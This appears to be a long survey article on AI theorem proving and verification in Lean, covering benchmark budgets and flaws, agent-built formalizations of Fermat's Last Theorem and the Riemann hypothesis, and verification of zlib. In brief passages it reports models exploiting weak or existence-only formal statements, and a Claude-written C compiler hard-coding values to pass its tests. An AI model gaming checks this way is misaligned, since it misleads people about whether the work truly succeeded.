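Lean rejects incorrect proofs, so a correct proof found after a thousand attempts is still valid. But a benchmark score means little without the resources used to achieve it. Tables list results from a single attempt as pass@1, but "attempt" no longer has a fixed meaning. In *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), an attempt is one complete proof, sampled independently of the others. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan et al., 2026) describes EasyProver, an Amazon Web Services system that runs on an unmodified Claude Fable 5. EasyProver gets one run per theorem, but in that run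 its agents can start further agents and test as many partial proofs as the time limit allows. The hardest proofs took more than 300 subagents.

Requena and colleagues reprint the PutnamBench leaderboard of January 2026, which gives budgets next to scores. These are some of its entries:

| System | Budget per problem | Solved, out of 672 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play Theorem Prover | 3,200 attempts | 8 |
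| GPT-5 in a simple agent | one run with 10 tool calls | 28 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 1,024 attempts | 47 |
| Aleph Prover | up to $100, average $23 | 500 |
| Aleph Prover | up to $400, average $54 | 637 |
| Aleph Prover | up to $1,400, average $68 | 668 |

A higher spending limit alone took Aleph Prover from 74% to 99%.

Reasoning effort can matter just as much. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, gave GPT-6 Luna ten theorems about Rust programs. It proved none of them at medium effort and eight at the highest setting. In Yao's rerun of the 2025 vericoding benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini solved none of the 423 tasks when it had to answer without reasoning, and 36.6% in an agent loop with ten calls. Yao also found that the benchmark's original software read only the first block of code in each reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote several blocks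 in 54% of its replies, often a draft followed by a correction, so the software ignored the corrections.

### Sets of theorems

In the competition benchmarks miniF2F and PutnamBench, a system must prove a fixed statement without adding axioms. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) reports that the best score on the miniF2F test problems rose from 29.2% in 2021, when the benchmark appeared, to 99.6% four years later. Some systems have since reached 100%.

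PutnamBench stayed difficult for only a little longer. Four systems are now reported to have solved all 672 problems, and EasyProver solved 669 in one run. Some problems ask for a number or a formula. One leaderboard track includes that answer in the statement and the other withholds it, and the top score on both is 100%. Neither benchmark can still rank the strongest systems, though both remain useful for comparing costs and testing small models.

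FormalQualBench has 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. In May 2026, *MerLean-Prover* (2026) proved 10 of them. The same system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, so graduate mathematics was still much harder for it than competition problems. Newer models have probably raised the score since. Each theorem is worth more than four percentage points, so a small lead could easily be luck.

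Competition problems use standard definitions and fit in one file, but a theorem in a working project may depend on definitions and lemmas from dozens of files. Tan describes Dalek Bench, in which models must fill in missing Lean proofs or repair broken ones inside an existing code repository. SorryDB collects unfinished proofs, marked with `sorry`, from public Lean projects and keeps adding new ones, so that the answers are less likely to be in a model's training data.

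The largest change has come on NTP4VC, a set of 600 proof obligations from industrial software. In the first tests, general models proved at most 1.7% and specialized provers at most 3.0%, with eight attempts each. EasyProver has since settled 597 of the 600, proving 588 and disproving 9. The early scores had suggested that skill at competition mathematics does not carry over to real code.

Ganguly and colleagues responded by building a harder set, AEGIS. An AI writes Rust solutions to programming problems from the website LeetCode, a translator turns them into Lean, and another AI writes properties for EasyProver to prove. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with a limit of 30 minutes per statement. The highest possible score is unknown because some of the unproved statements may be false.

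Manrique and colleagues try to avoid a maximum altogether. Each of SqueezeBench's ten problems concerns a quantity f(n) that mathematicians know only for small or special values of n. One is the length of the shortest ruler with n marks on which no distance between two marks occurs twice. With three marks, at 0, 1 and 3, the length is 3. The benchmark keeps a lower and an upper bound as Lean functions, and a new entry has to come with three proofs:

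- The new function is a correct bound.
- It is at least as good as the current record for every n.
- It is better for at least one n.

Each new record on SqueezeBench makes the next one harder to set. Agents running Claude Opus 5 proved that a Golomb ruler with 28 marks can have length 1,570. Agents with newer models started from that record and reached 585, the known optimum. They improved 19 of the 20 records. The agents could search the web, and with one possible exception their bounds do not go beyond the published literature. So far, SqueezeBench has mostly measured how well agents formalize known results. It could measure discovery once its records match the best published bounds.

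### Leaked answers, faulty statements and new versions of Lean

Solutions to old competition problems are easy to find online, and a model may have read them in training. Its proof is still correct, but the score is then weaker evidence of how well the model can prove new problems. For this reason, *Pythagoras-Prover* includes a test on altered versions of miniF2F's statements. Testing on problems from new contests is simpler. EasyProver proved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which were a few months old.

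Serbanuta and colleagues offer a rare comparison of a model's results with and without published proofs. VeriContest, a set of 1,007 programming problems in Rust, has had its Verus proofs on GitHub since May 2026, before Claude Opus 5.5 was released. The researchers gave Opus the 50 problems with the longest published proofs, and it solved 49 in Verus within ten attempts, 18 of them on the first. They also ran 47 of these problems in Lean, where nobody had published any proofs. Opus agents proved all 65 theorems from those problems, 50 of them at the first official check, so Opus clearly did not need a published proof to copy. The two first-try rates aren't comparable, because the Lean agents had better tools and could test their work between checks.

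Faulty statements are common enough to affect scores. On VERINA, a set of 189 verification tasks in Lean, Harmonic's Aristotle proved 160 of the theorems and proved the negation of another 23, so about one task in eight was false as written. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites Harmonic's own figure of 10% for errors in the specifications.

Some papers now count a task as "resolved" if the system proves either the statement or its negation. EasyProver's 100% on VERINA is such a score, so it does not mean that all 189 programs are correct, and it is not comparable with older scores that count only proofs. On miniF2F, however, 100% means that the system proved every statement, so the copy it used contained no false ones.

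A statement can also be true but far too weak. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from FVAPPS, a large set of problems with AI-written specifications. The task is to find the smallest amount of money that wins every vote in an election. The formal theorems require, among other things, that the answer is not negative and stays below a certain total. A function that always returns 0 satisfies all the theorems.

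*Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that models in applied mathematics exploit formal statements that only assert existence. An exercise may ask for the point where a function is smallest, while its formal version says only that such a point exists. Models then prove this from a general theorem about continuous functions without finding the point. The paper's benchmark, AMBER, requires the model to define the point first and then prove that it is the minimum. This still leaves a gap, because Lean's axiom of choice permits a definition that amounts to "some point with this property". SqueezeBench closes a similar gap by computing every new bound for each n up to 100.

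Updates to Lean change benchmarks too. Only 143 of CLEVER's 161 tasks still work in Lean 4.32. EasyProver resolved 113 of them, which is 79% of the remaining tasks and 70% of the original set. *Pythagoras-Prover* was tested on Lean 4.9 to match earlier work, although other current benchmarks use versions up to 4.35. A model that has learned today's Mathlib may fail on the old version for reasons unrelated to mathematics, just as outdated imports hurt the Gemini models in Requena and colleagues' experiment. Published PutnamBench percentages also use different totals of 657, 660 or 672 problems.

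### Specification, program and proof

Benchmarks for verified programs differ in how much the system has to write. CLEVER asks for the specification, the program and the proof. Its 161 problems come from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, and each has two tasks:

- The system reads a description in English, writes a formal specification, and proves it equivalent to a hidden one that a person wrote.
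- The system writes a program and proves that it meets the person's specification.

Problem 53, which asks for the sum of two integers, looks like this:

```
hidden specification:     result − x − y = 0
system's specification:   result = x + y
system's program:         x + y
```

The system gets the hidden specification only when it has to write the proofs. For the first task, it must prove that any program that meets one specification on all inputs also meets the other. If the person's specification is right, this tests whether the system understood the problem as the person did.

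CLEVER deliberately makes its hidden specifications indirect to keep systems from copying programs out of them. A specification such as `result = x + y` would let a system copy the right-hand side as its program. A recursive function for Fibonacci numbers would also reveal the solution, so CLEVER defines a relation between n and the nth Fibonacci number that Lean cannot run. A specification took 25 minutes to write on average, and a second person spent another 15 minutes reviewing it.

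Thakur and colleagues gave each system 600 seconds per problem. Problem 53 was the only one that any system solved from start to finish. Claude 3.7 with the proof agent Copra proved programs correct for 14 problems but specifications equivalent for only two, with one problem in both groups. Equivalence proofs were longer because they have to relate two specifications that may have little in common.

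Later papers use the same problems for easier tasks, which makes progress look faster than it is:

| What the system had to write | System | Result on CLEVER's problems |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, program and both proofs | Best systems in 2025 | 1 of 161 |
| Program and proof | Nine models from 2025 combined | 8.1% of 161 |
| Proof or disproof | EasyProver, 2026 | 113 of 143 |

The last result is impressive, but it says nothing about whether EasyProver could have written the specifications.

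VERINA can test all three parts separately. When it appeared, models did worst on proofs, and the best model proved only 4.9% in one attempt. EasyProver's score of 189 out of 189 is also for proofs. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) uses VERINA for a different task, in which the system gets the specification and writes both the program and the proof. In Yao's experiment, GPT-5.4 reached 96.3% on a task of that kind with 50 calls.

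Each of VeriBench's 113 tasks gives the system existing Python code and documentation. The system writes a Lean version with specifications and tests, then proves theorems about it. This is close to what a company with old code would need, but it is harder to score because a system that writes its own theorems can make them easy to prove.

### Dafny, Verus and Lean

The 2025 vericoding benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues has 12,504 specifications in three languages, each requiring a program and a proof. The headline success rates were 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean, where a task counts as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model for each language solved 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean.

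The models solved Dafny tasks at about three times the rate of Lean tasks, but the tasks differed, so this doesn't show that Dafny is three times easier for AI. On the HumanEval problems, the nine models together solved 93.2% in Dafny and 8.1% in Lean. The Lean versions came from CLEVER, whose specifications are deliberately hard to copy, while an AI had produced the Dafny specifications from Python. A quarter of all Lean tasks used a feature so new that models had little exposure to it, and the models solved only 7.6% of these. Without them, Lean's combined rate rises from 27% to about 33%. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

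Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri to make the comparison fair. It has 77 textbook algorithms, such as sorting and finding shortest paths, and experts wrote specifications for each with the same meaning in all three languages. An AI judge rejects solutions that verify but use a different algorithm from the one requested, such as a simpler, slower one.

| Model | Repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
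|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Dafny still leads, so mismatched tasks don't fully explain its advantage. The order of the other two languages depends on the model. The judge also has a large effect. Lean accepted 23.4% of GPT-5.3 Codex's solutions, and the judge then rejected half of those.

Even AlgoVeri does not completely isolate the effect of the language. A specification that reads naturally in Dafny can be awkward in Lean, which Zhao and colleagues accept in order to keep the meaning equal. Models may also have seen more Lean mathematics than Lean programs in training, as Bursuc and colleagues suspect. The models' difficulties also differed by language. In Dafny, they could usually write valid code and concentrate on the logic. In Verus they struggled with syntax, and in Lean they had trouble finding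 proof steps and sometimes invented lemmas.

The budget also affects results here. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, solved 7.0% of the Lean tasks in one run of 15 rounds and 14.3% in ten runs, which put it ahead of both models in the table.

With the newest models, the gap between languages has nearly disappeared on some problem sets. GPT-5.5 proved 13.95% of VeriContest's programs in Verus with one attempt. Opus 5.5, with up to ten attempts, solved 49 of the 50 problems that Serbanuta and colleagues tried in Verus. Opus 5.5 agents also proved all 1,325 theorems of the full set in Lean, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. Serbanuta and colleagues sell verification with Lean, but their Verus result was as good as their Lean result and slightly cheaper per proof. So the low rates of 2025 were largely due to weaker models and small budgets.

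### Measuring more than success

Two proofs of the same theorem get the same score on all these benchmarks, even if one is 27 tokens long and the other is 1,754. Length matters to library maintainers because long proofs slow down every build.

The Lean Refactor Arena, a competition held in 2026, scores such differences. An entrant receives a working Lean proof and tries to make it shorter and faster to check. Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Par for the Proof*, describe an entry built around GPT-6.1 Sol and explain the scoring:

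```
score = (% of length saved
       + % of checking work saved
       + % of other Lean versions that accept it) / 3
```

An unchanged proof that works in every version scores 33.3. The final set has 60 proofs, 10 from PutnamBench and 50 from Lean projects on subjects such as physics, cryptography and computer science. Entrants could spend at most $3 per proof on AI models.

Rao and colleagues' agent proposes a new proof, measures it in Lean and keeps it only if the score improves. Measuring a whole file took about four and a half minutes, so Rao and colleagues wrote a metaprogram that loads everything above the theorem once and then measures each new proof in about six seconds. This made it practical to run more than 13,000 measurements. The official score was 87.88. On average, the proofs became 80% shorter and took 83% less work to check, and they passed all 67 checks on other Lean versions.

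More attempts raised the score more than better advice did. Halving the token price doubled the number of measurements and raised the score by one point. Extra lemma suggestions made no clear difference, and splitting the work between a planner and a worker lowered the score.

The 1,754-token proof solved a 1964 Putnam problem. The agent recognized the problem as a case of a theorem in Mathlib and reduced the proof to 27 tokens. A mathematician would probably find this clearer than the original 294 lines, because it names the idea behind the result. But the new proof ends with `grind`, which leaves the reader to work out how the last details follow. The Arena does not score readability, and a shorter proof can be harder to understand.

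It also does not measure how much work it takes to repair a proof. Testing on several existing versions of Lean favors proofs that do not depend on details of one version, but it does not show how long an agent would need to repair a proof when a future version of Mathlib changes a definition. Dalek Bench comes closer to measuring this because it includes repair tasks.

Good definitions and reusable lemmas are even harder to score. In the Arena, Rao and colleagues' agent can change only the body of one proof, so it gets no credit for a lemma that would shorten ten other proofs. Benchmarks with fixed statements have the same limitation, because someone has already chosen the definitions. SqueezeBench gives a little credit for reuse, since each new bound can build on the last. None of these benchmarks scores new tactics.

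## Mathematics formalized by teams of agents

In a large formalization, the agents start with one final theorem and have to come up with the definitions and thousands of intermediate statements themselves, whereas benchmarks supply the statements to prove. The two largest examples, a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, date from 2026. Nobody has repeated either project with a different model or method, so they show that such work is possible but provide less evidence about why it worked.

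### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The proof is 129 pages long, including a companion paper he wrote with Richard Taylor. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize a more modern proof in Lean since 2024. The project is funded until 2029 and aims by then to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents proved the whole theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

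The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument. It assumes that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p and uses these numbers to define an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Wiles's argument shows that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Theorems by Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet then imply that a much simpler modular form of a particular kind must also exist. No such form exists, so the equation has no solution. Wiles could cite these theorems and many others, but the agents had to prove them in Lean, at least in the special cases they needed, and Mathlib lacked much of the underlying theory.

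People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the final theorem. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who began the project, occasionally set priorities, with instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and from an older formalization of a special case.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Length of the successful run | 11 days |
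| Theorems in the final proof | 29,511 |
| Smaller lemmas inside the proof files | about 533,000 |
| Lines of Lean | about 13 million, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion |

The token count comes from a separate announcement by Anthropic, which describes the model as internal and roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Six billion tokens for 13 million lines is about 460 tokens per line. A line of Lean rarely needs more than a few dozen, so most of the output must have been reasoning, messages, reviews and abandoned attempts. Anthropic does not give the cost, but at an assumed $50 per million output tokens, the output alone would cost $300,000. The text the agents read and the computers that ran Lean would add to that.

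### A graph of statements

Anthropic's first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Work from these attempts still accounts for about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform built by Peng's group at Columbia University. Its main idea is to store the statement of a theorem separately from its proofs (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Prove2Me*). Once an agent has posted a statement, nobody can change it. Any agent can then submit a proof of the statement or of its negation. A proof may import other statements from the platform, even if nobody has proved them yet.

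The earlier outline of `at_least_two`, for example, left two claims marked `sorry`. On Prove2Me, each claim would be a separate theorem, and the short argument combining them would be a finished proof that imports both. The platform would accept this argument immediately, and would mark `at_least_two` as proved once both claims had proofs.

Repeating this step produces a graph with Fermat's Last Theorem at the top and open statements at the edges. An agent can pick an open statement and work on it without knowing anything about the proofs above it. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one file makes Lean recompile every file that depends on it, and earlier teams of agents lost time waiting to merge their changes. An agent with an empty context can also read the graph to see what is proved and what is missing. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for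 existing results and avoid posting duplicates.

The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They were bad at predicting how long a step would take. On the morning of the fifth day, the estimate in their shared plan for the rest of Mazur's theorem was one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. A later step estimated at "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. Another agent estimated a few days for a lemma that, as stated, required Ribet's theorem, which was itself estimated to take months.

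The last open statement was proved at 10 p.m. on August 17. Within seconds the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem, Ribet's theorem and the central step of Wiles's argument as proved, because the proofs of all three had been complete except for results they depended on.

### Reviewing statements before proving them

A false intermediate statement can waste a great deal of work. One agent may keep trying to prove it while others write arguments that depend on it and can't be used in the finished proof. It can't make the final theorem wrong, because no agent will ever prove the false statement.

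Prove2Me therefore normally requires a person to approve the goal, the main definitions and a list of milestones. An agent that sees only the Lean code translates it back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the original source. In the Fermat run, Claude agents reviewed one another's statements, usually before work on the proofs began.

About an hour and a half before the end, a reviewing agent wrongly approved a lemma which concluded that two maps, F and G, are equal because their multiples r·F and r·G are equal. Another agent objected, and the reviewer found its mistake. Some nonzero points become zero when multiplied by r, so adding such a point to F gives a different map with the same multiple. Similarly, on a 12-hour clock, 3 × 1 and 3 × 5 both give 3 o'clock. That morning, a different false lemma had passed one review but failed a second, in which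 an agent calculated a case that the first reviewer had only argued about.

Anthropic reports that reviews caught "several" false statements early. It does not say how many false statements the reviews missed or how much time they took, so readers cannot tell how much the reviews helped. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, and Anthropic has not verified the mathematics in them.

### From "proved" to checked

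Prove2Me checks each proof only against the statements it imports, so in principle two statements could each be proved by assuming the other, and both proofs would pass. When a person on the team asked whether the whole theorem was now formalized, a Claude agent answered that it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. A day later it built them as a single Lean project, which rules out circular arguments because Lean does not allow circular imports. The build fails if any proof contains `sorry` or if the final theorem depends on an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. The build also derives Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version. Two outside tools, comparator and the independent checker nanoda, then accepted the released files.

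Fermat's Last Theorem suits this method unusually well. Its statement involves only whole numbers and powers, so a person can read it in a minute, and errors in the agents' definitions of modular curves can't change its meaning. If the theorem were about modular curves, a reader would also have to check those definitions.

### Maintaining 13 million lines

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what would keep the proof out of Mathlib. Claude gave a long list of problems:

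- Around 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files are exact copies of statements found in other proof files. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.
- More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines. Mathlib itself has two such files.
- Lean normally stops a computation that runs too long. About 11,700 files set their own limits, some at 2,000 times the default and some with no limit at all.
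- A complete build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 GiB of memory.

Much of the duplication comes from the design that made parallel work possible. Agents could search for and import the theorems on the platform, but they couldn't import the half million smaller lemmas inside each other's proofs, so it was easier to prove a small fact again. Another 31% of the text is generated code that switches off parts of the library so that each proof keeps the environment it was written for.

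Updating the proof also takes a lot of work. Moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%), and 5,672 of those needed individual repairs. At one release a month, that is about three months of changes. Agents can do such repairs, but Anthropic does not report what they cost, so it is unclear how long such a proof would be worth keeping up to date.

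Buzzard told Anthropic that machine-written formalizations "are now robust enough to be built upon". This is clearly true inside the project, where proofs depend on many layers of earlier ones. The theorems are less useful outside it. The agents proved Mazur's and Ribet's theorems only in the cases they needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. The files also have no comments. Claude suggested that people could use them as a reference when writing general versions for Mathlib. Mathlib had more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting in mid-2026, and it requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them.

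### The Riemann hypothesis archive

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which play the same role for primes in arithmetic progressions.

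The Fermat agents had a published argument to follow, but the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis was new. Alpöge released a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the archive contains 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. A version in ordinary prose had passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

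An expert did much more in this project than in the Fermat run. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with OpenAI's collection of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge supplied the general strategy and credits Claude with the decisive idea. He writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

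The most important checks took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the archive compiles, that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and that Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accept the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein separately checked the proof at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the checker nanoda went through 1,484,729 declarations without finding an error.

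The archive was even harder to work with than the Fermat proof. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, it took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. Volunteers tried to shrink it by deleting everything the final theorems did not use, but they could remove only about 8%, and their shorter version never compiled.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It comes in a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels, and all of them accepted it.

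| Proof | Lines of Lean | Files | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat | 13 million | 60,474 | 5 h 52 min on 96 cores |
| Riemann, original | 17 million | 175,187 | 21 hours on a large cloud machine |
| Riemann, compact edition | 76,000 | 792 | 1–2 hours on 12 cores, with Mathlib already built |

Deleting unused code failed because the proof used nearly all of it. The rewrite removed more than 99% of the lines by proving the same results more concisely.

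Line counts are therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics a project contains. Fortnow (2026), in *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, mentions a standard measure, the de Bruijn factor, which is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The Fermat proof has roughly 100,000 lines of Lean for each page of the 1995 proof, but this ratio combines the detail that Lean requires, the proofs of theorems that Wiles could cite, and the agents' duplicated work. The Riemann rewrite also suggests that the Fermat proof may have maintenance problems because it is a first draft, though nobody has shown that it would shrink as much as the Riemann proof did.

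The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the whole approach in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It argued that no human could claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The checks have since given very strong grounds for certainty, but the objection about understanding is harder to answer. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements and leaves their proofs to the Lean code.

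People can use the theorem before they understand its proof. Someone had already formalized the link between the Riemann hypothesis and Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors. Maier reports that volunteers could combine the two results into a checked proof of Robin's inequality because Alpöge's theorem uses Mathlib's definition. The special cases in the Fermat proof are much harder to reuse this way.

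### Model, platform or budget

DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory behind Prove2Me, argues that the Fermat project shows that an agent's environment matters as much as its model. The early attempts failed without the platform and a later one succeeded with it, so the platform probably helped. But Anthropic does not say how many attempts failed, how long they ran, or whether they used the same model and number of agents. The successful run also built on some of the work from the failed attempts.

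Chen and colleagues describe four smaller projects on the platform and compare them with an earlier project that did not use it, in which 30,000 agents formalized a textbook on algebraic combinatorics:

| Project | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook, without Prove2Me | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 | $100,000 |
| Textbook on bandit algorithms | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
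| Paper on matrix completion | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Theorem in complexity theory | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
| Textbook on linear optimization | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |

The cost figures are 250 times lower for a project of similar size, but they measure different things. The $100,000 is an estimate of the computing cost at the developer's usage-based prices. The other figures are monthly subscription fees, which may be far below the cost of the computing. The older project also used Claude Opus 4.5, while the newer ones used stronger models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the models from that of the platform. That would require running the same model on the same project with and without Prove2Me.

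The subscription figures show that work on this scale no longer requires a company's budget. In another small test, Anthropic researchers with three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

It is much less clear whether other mathematicians could repeat the Riemann result. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage guesses that skill in working with AI and access to better models and more computing power both contributed to Alpöge's success, but does not know how much each did.

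Published accounts also favor projects that succeeded. Prove2Me now lists 186 projects, according to DAPLab, but Chen and colleagues report only on finished ones. A count of stalled projects and the tokens used on them would show how reliably teams of agents can do this work.

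## Software verified by AI agents

Most software has no precise statement of what it should do, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem had a precise statement centuries before anyone formalized it. A program's requirements are scattered over manuals, tests and the expectations of its users, so anyone verifying it must first decide what to prove. AI agents verified a great deal of software in 2026, but they proved very different things about it, and a proof that a program never crashes is much weaker than a proof that it does what it is meant to do.

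### A compression library in Lean

In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib to Lean with little human guidance. zlib is a C library for compressing data, and countless programs contain it. De Moura describes four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format, including DEFLATE, the algorithm at its core.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing test suite.
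3. Claude stated key properties as theorems and proved them.
4. Claude began a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the readable one. This step was still under way when de Moura wrote.

The main theorem states that, for any sequence of bytes shorter than one gibibyte (1,073,741,824 bytes) and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data succeeds and returns the original.

The size condition comes from Lean's termination requirement, not from compression. Lean requires evidence that a recursive function terminates, and when that is hard to show, programmers often give the function a counter, called fuel, that decreases with every step. The function stops when the counter reaches zero, so a proof has to show that it finishes its work before then. Claude chose a size limit that made this easy to prove. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have eliminated the condition.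 Because of it, the theorem doesn't cover a file of two gibibytes, even if the program handles the file correctly.

The round-trip property also doesn't establish that the program compresses anything or follows the format correctly. A "compressor" and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it, as would a pair that misreads the format in the same way and cannot exchange files with any other program. The evidence against such faults is that the program passes the test suite. De Moura's claim that this confirmed the two versions behave the same is too strong. In the same essay, he criticizes a C compiler written by Claude for hard-coding values to satisfy its tests.

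The biggest security gap is that the theorem covers only data that the library's own compressor produced, so it doesn't cover files that attackers craft without a compressor.

### Fuzzing the verified library

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, recounts how a programmer had Claude fuzz the Lean version of zlib in April 2026, which means running it on a huge number of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, so that signs that the code was verified would not lead Claude to stop early. Sixteen fuzzers ran the program almost 106 million times in about 19 hours, and Claude also wrote 48 files modeled on known attacks against zlib.

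Claude found no memory errors in the Lean code but found two faults outside it. Both begin with a 156-byte ZIP file whose header gives a false size for the compressed data. The program passed this size to Lean's file-reading function without checking it against the actual file size.

If a file's header lists a size of several exabytes, Lean tries to reserve that much memory and the program crashes. An attacker could use such a file to shut down a service, so this is a denial-of-service fault.

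A claim of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, does more damage. Lean's runtime, the C and C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, adds 24 bytes for its own bookkeeping. The sum is too large for 64 bits and wraps around:

```
24 + (2^64 − 1)  =  2^64 + 23   which the machine stores as   23
```

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes, reads the file into them and overwrites adjacent memory. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 until then, although a program has to request an unreasonably large size to trigger it. A fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

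Neither fault contradicts the theorem, which is about only two functions, one that compresses and one that decompresses. The code that reads ZIP archives is a separate module, and nobody had proved anything about it. The post at first describes the program under test as purely verified code, but later explains that this module was never verified. The memory allocator is a C++ function that Lean's logic does not represent. In the logic, a byte array has a length, but there is no allocation step in which an addition could overflow.

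A proof that the archive reader never requests more bytes than the file contains would have ruled out the crash. It would also have blocked this route to the overflow, without anyone noticing the fault in the runtime. An earlier fuzzing study of CompCert, the verified C compiler, similarly found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimizations.

Fuzzing found no memory errors in 106 million runs, which is impressive, but much of this is due to the Lean language itself. Lean checks array bounds and manages memory automatically, even in code that has no theorems. The fuzzers also looked mainly for crashes, so they did little to test whether decompression returns the right data.

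### Fuzz tests as theorems

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Maintainers contribute small test programs, each of which takes some bytes and passes them to a library, for example as an image to decode. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude turned such tests into theorems:

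```
fuzz test:   run the program on many inputs and watch for a crash
theorem:     for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally
```

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 tests from 123 libraries exit normally, meaning that they do not crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion. The work took a few weeks.

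Fuzzing cannot cover so many inputs. The zlib fuzzers completed about 1,500 runs per second. At that speed, trying every eight-byte input would take about 380 million years.

Existing tests also serve as specifications, so nobody has to write 239 of them. But each theorem proves only what its test checks. If a test decodes an image and ignores the result, the theorem shows only that the decoder does not crash, so a decoder that returned a blank image for every file would pass. If the test also asserts that re-encoding the image returns the same data, the theorem covers that too. Functions that no test calls remain unverified.

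Anthropic and Theorem compiled each test and its library into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. Claude then proved theorems in Rocq about how the compiled instructions behave. The proofs require a mathematical model of each instruction and of Linux's responses to the program, but they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

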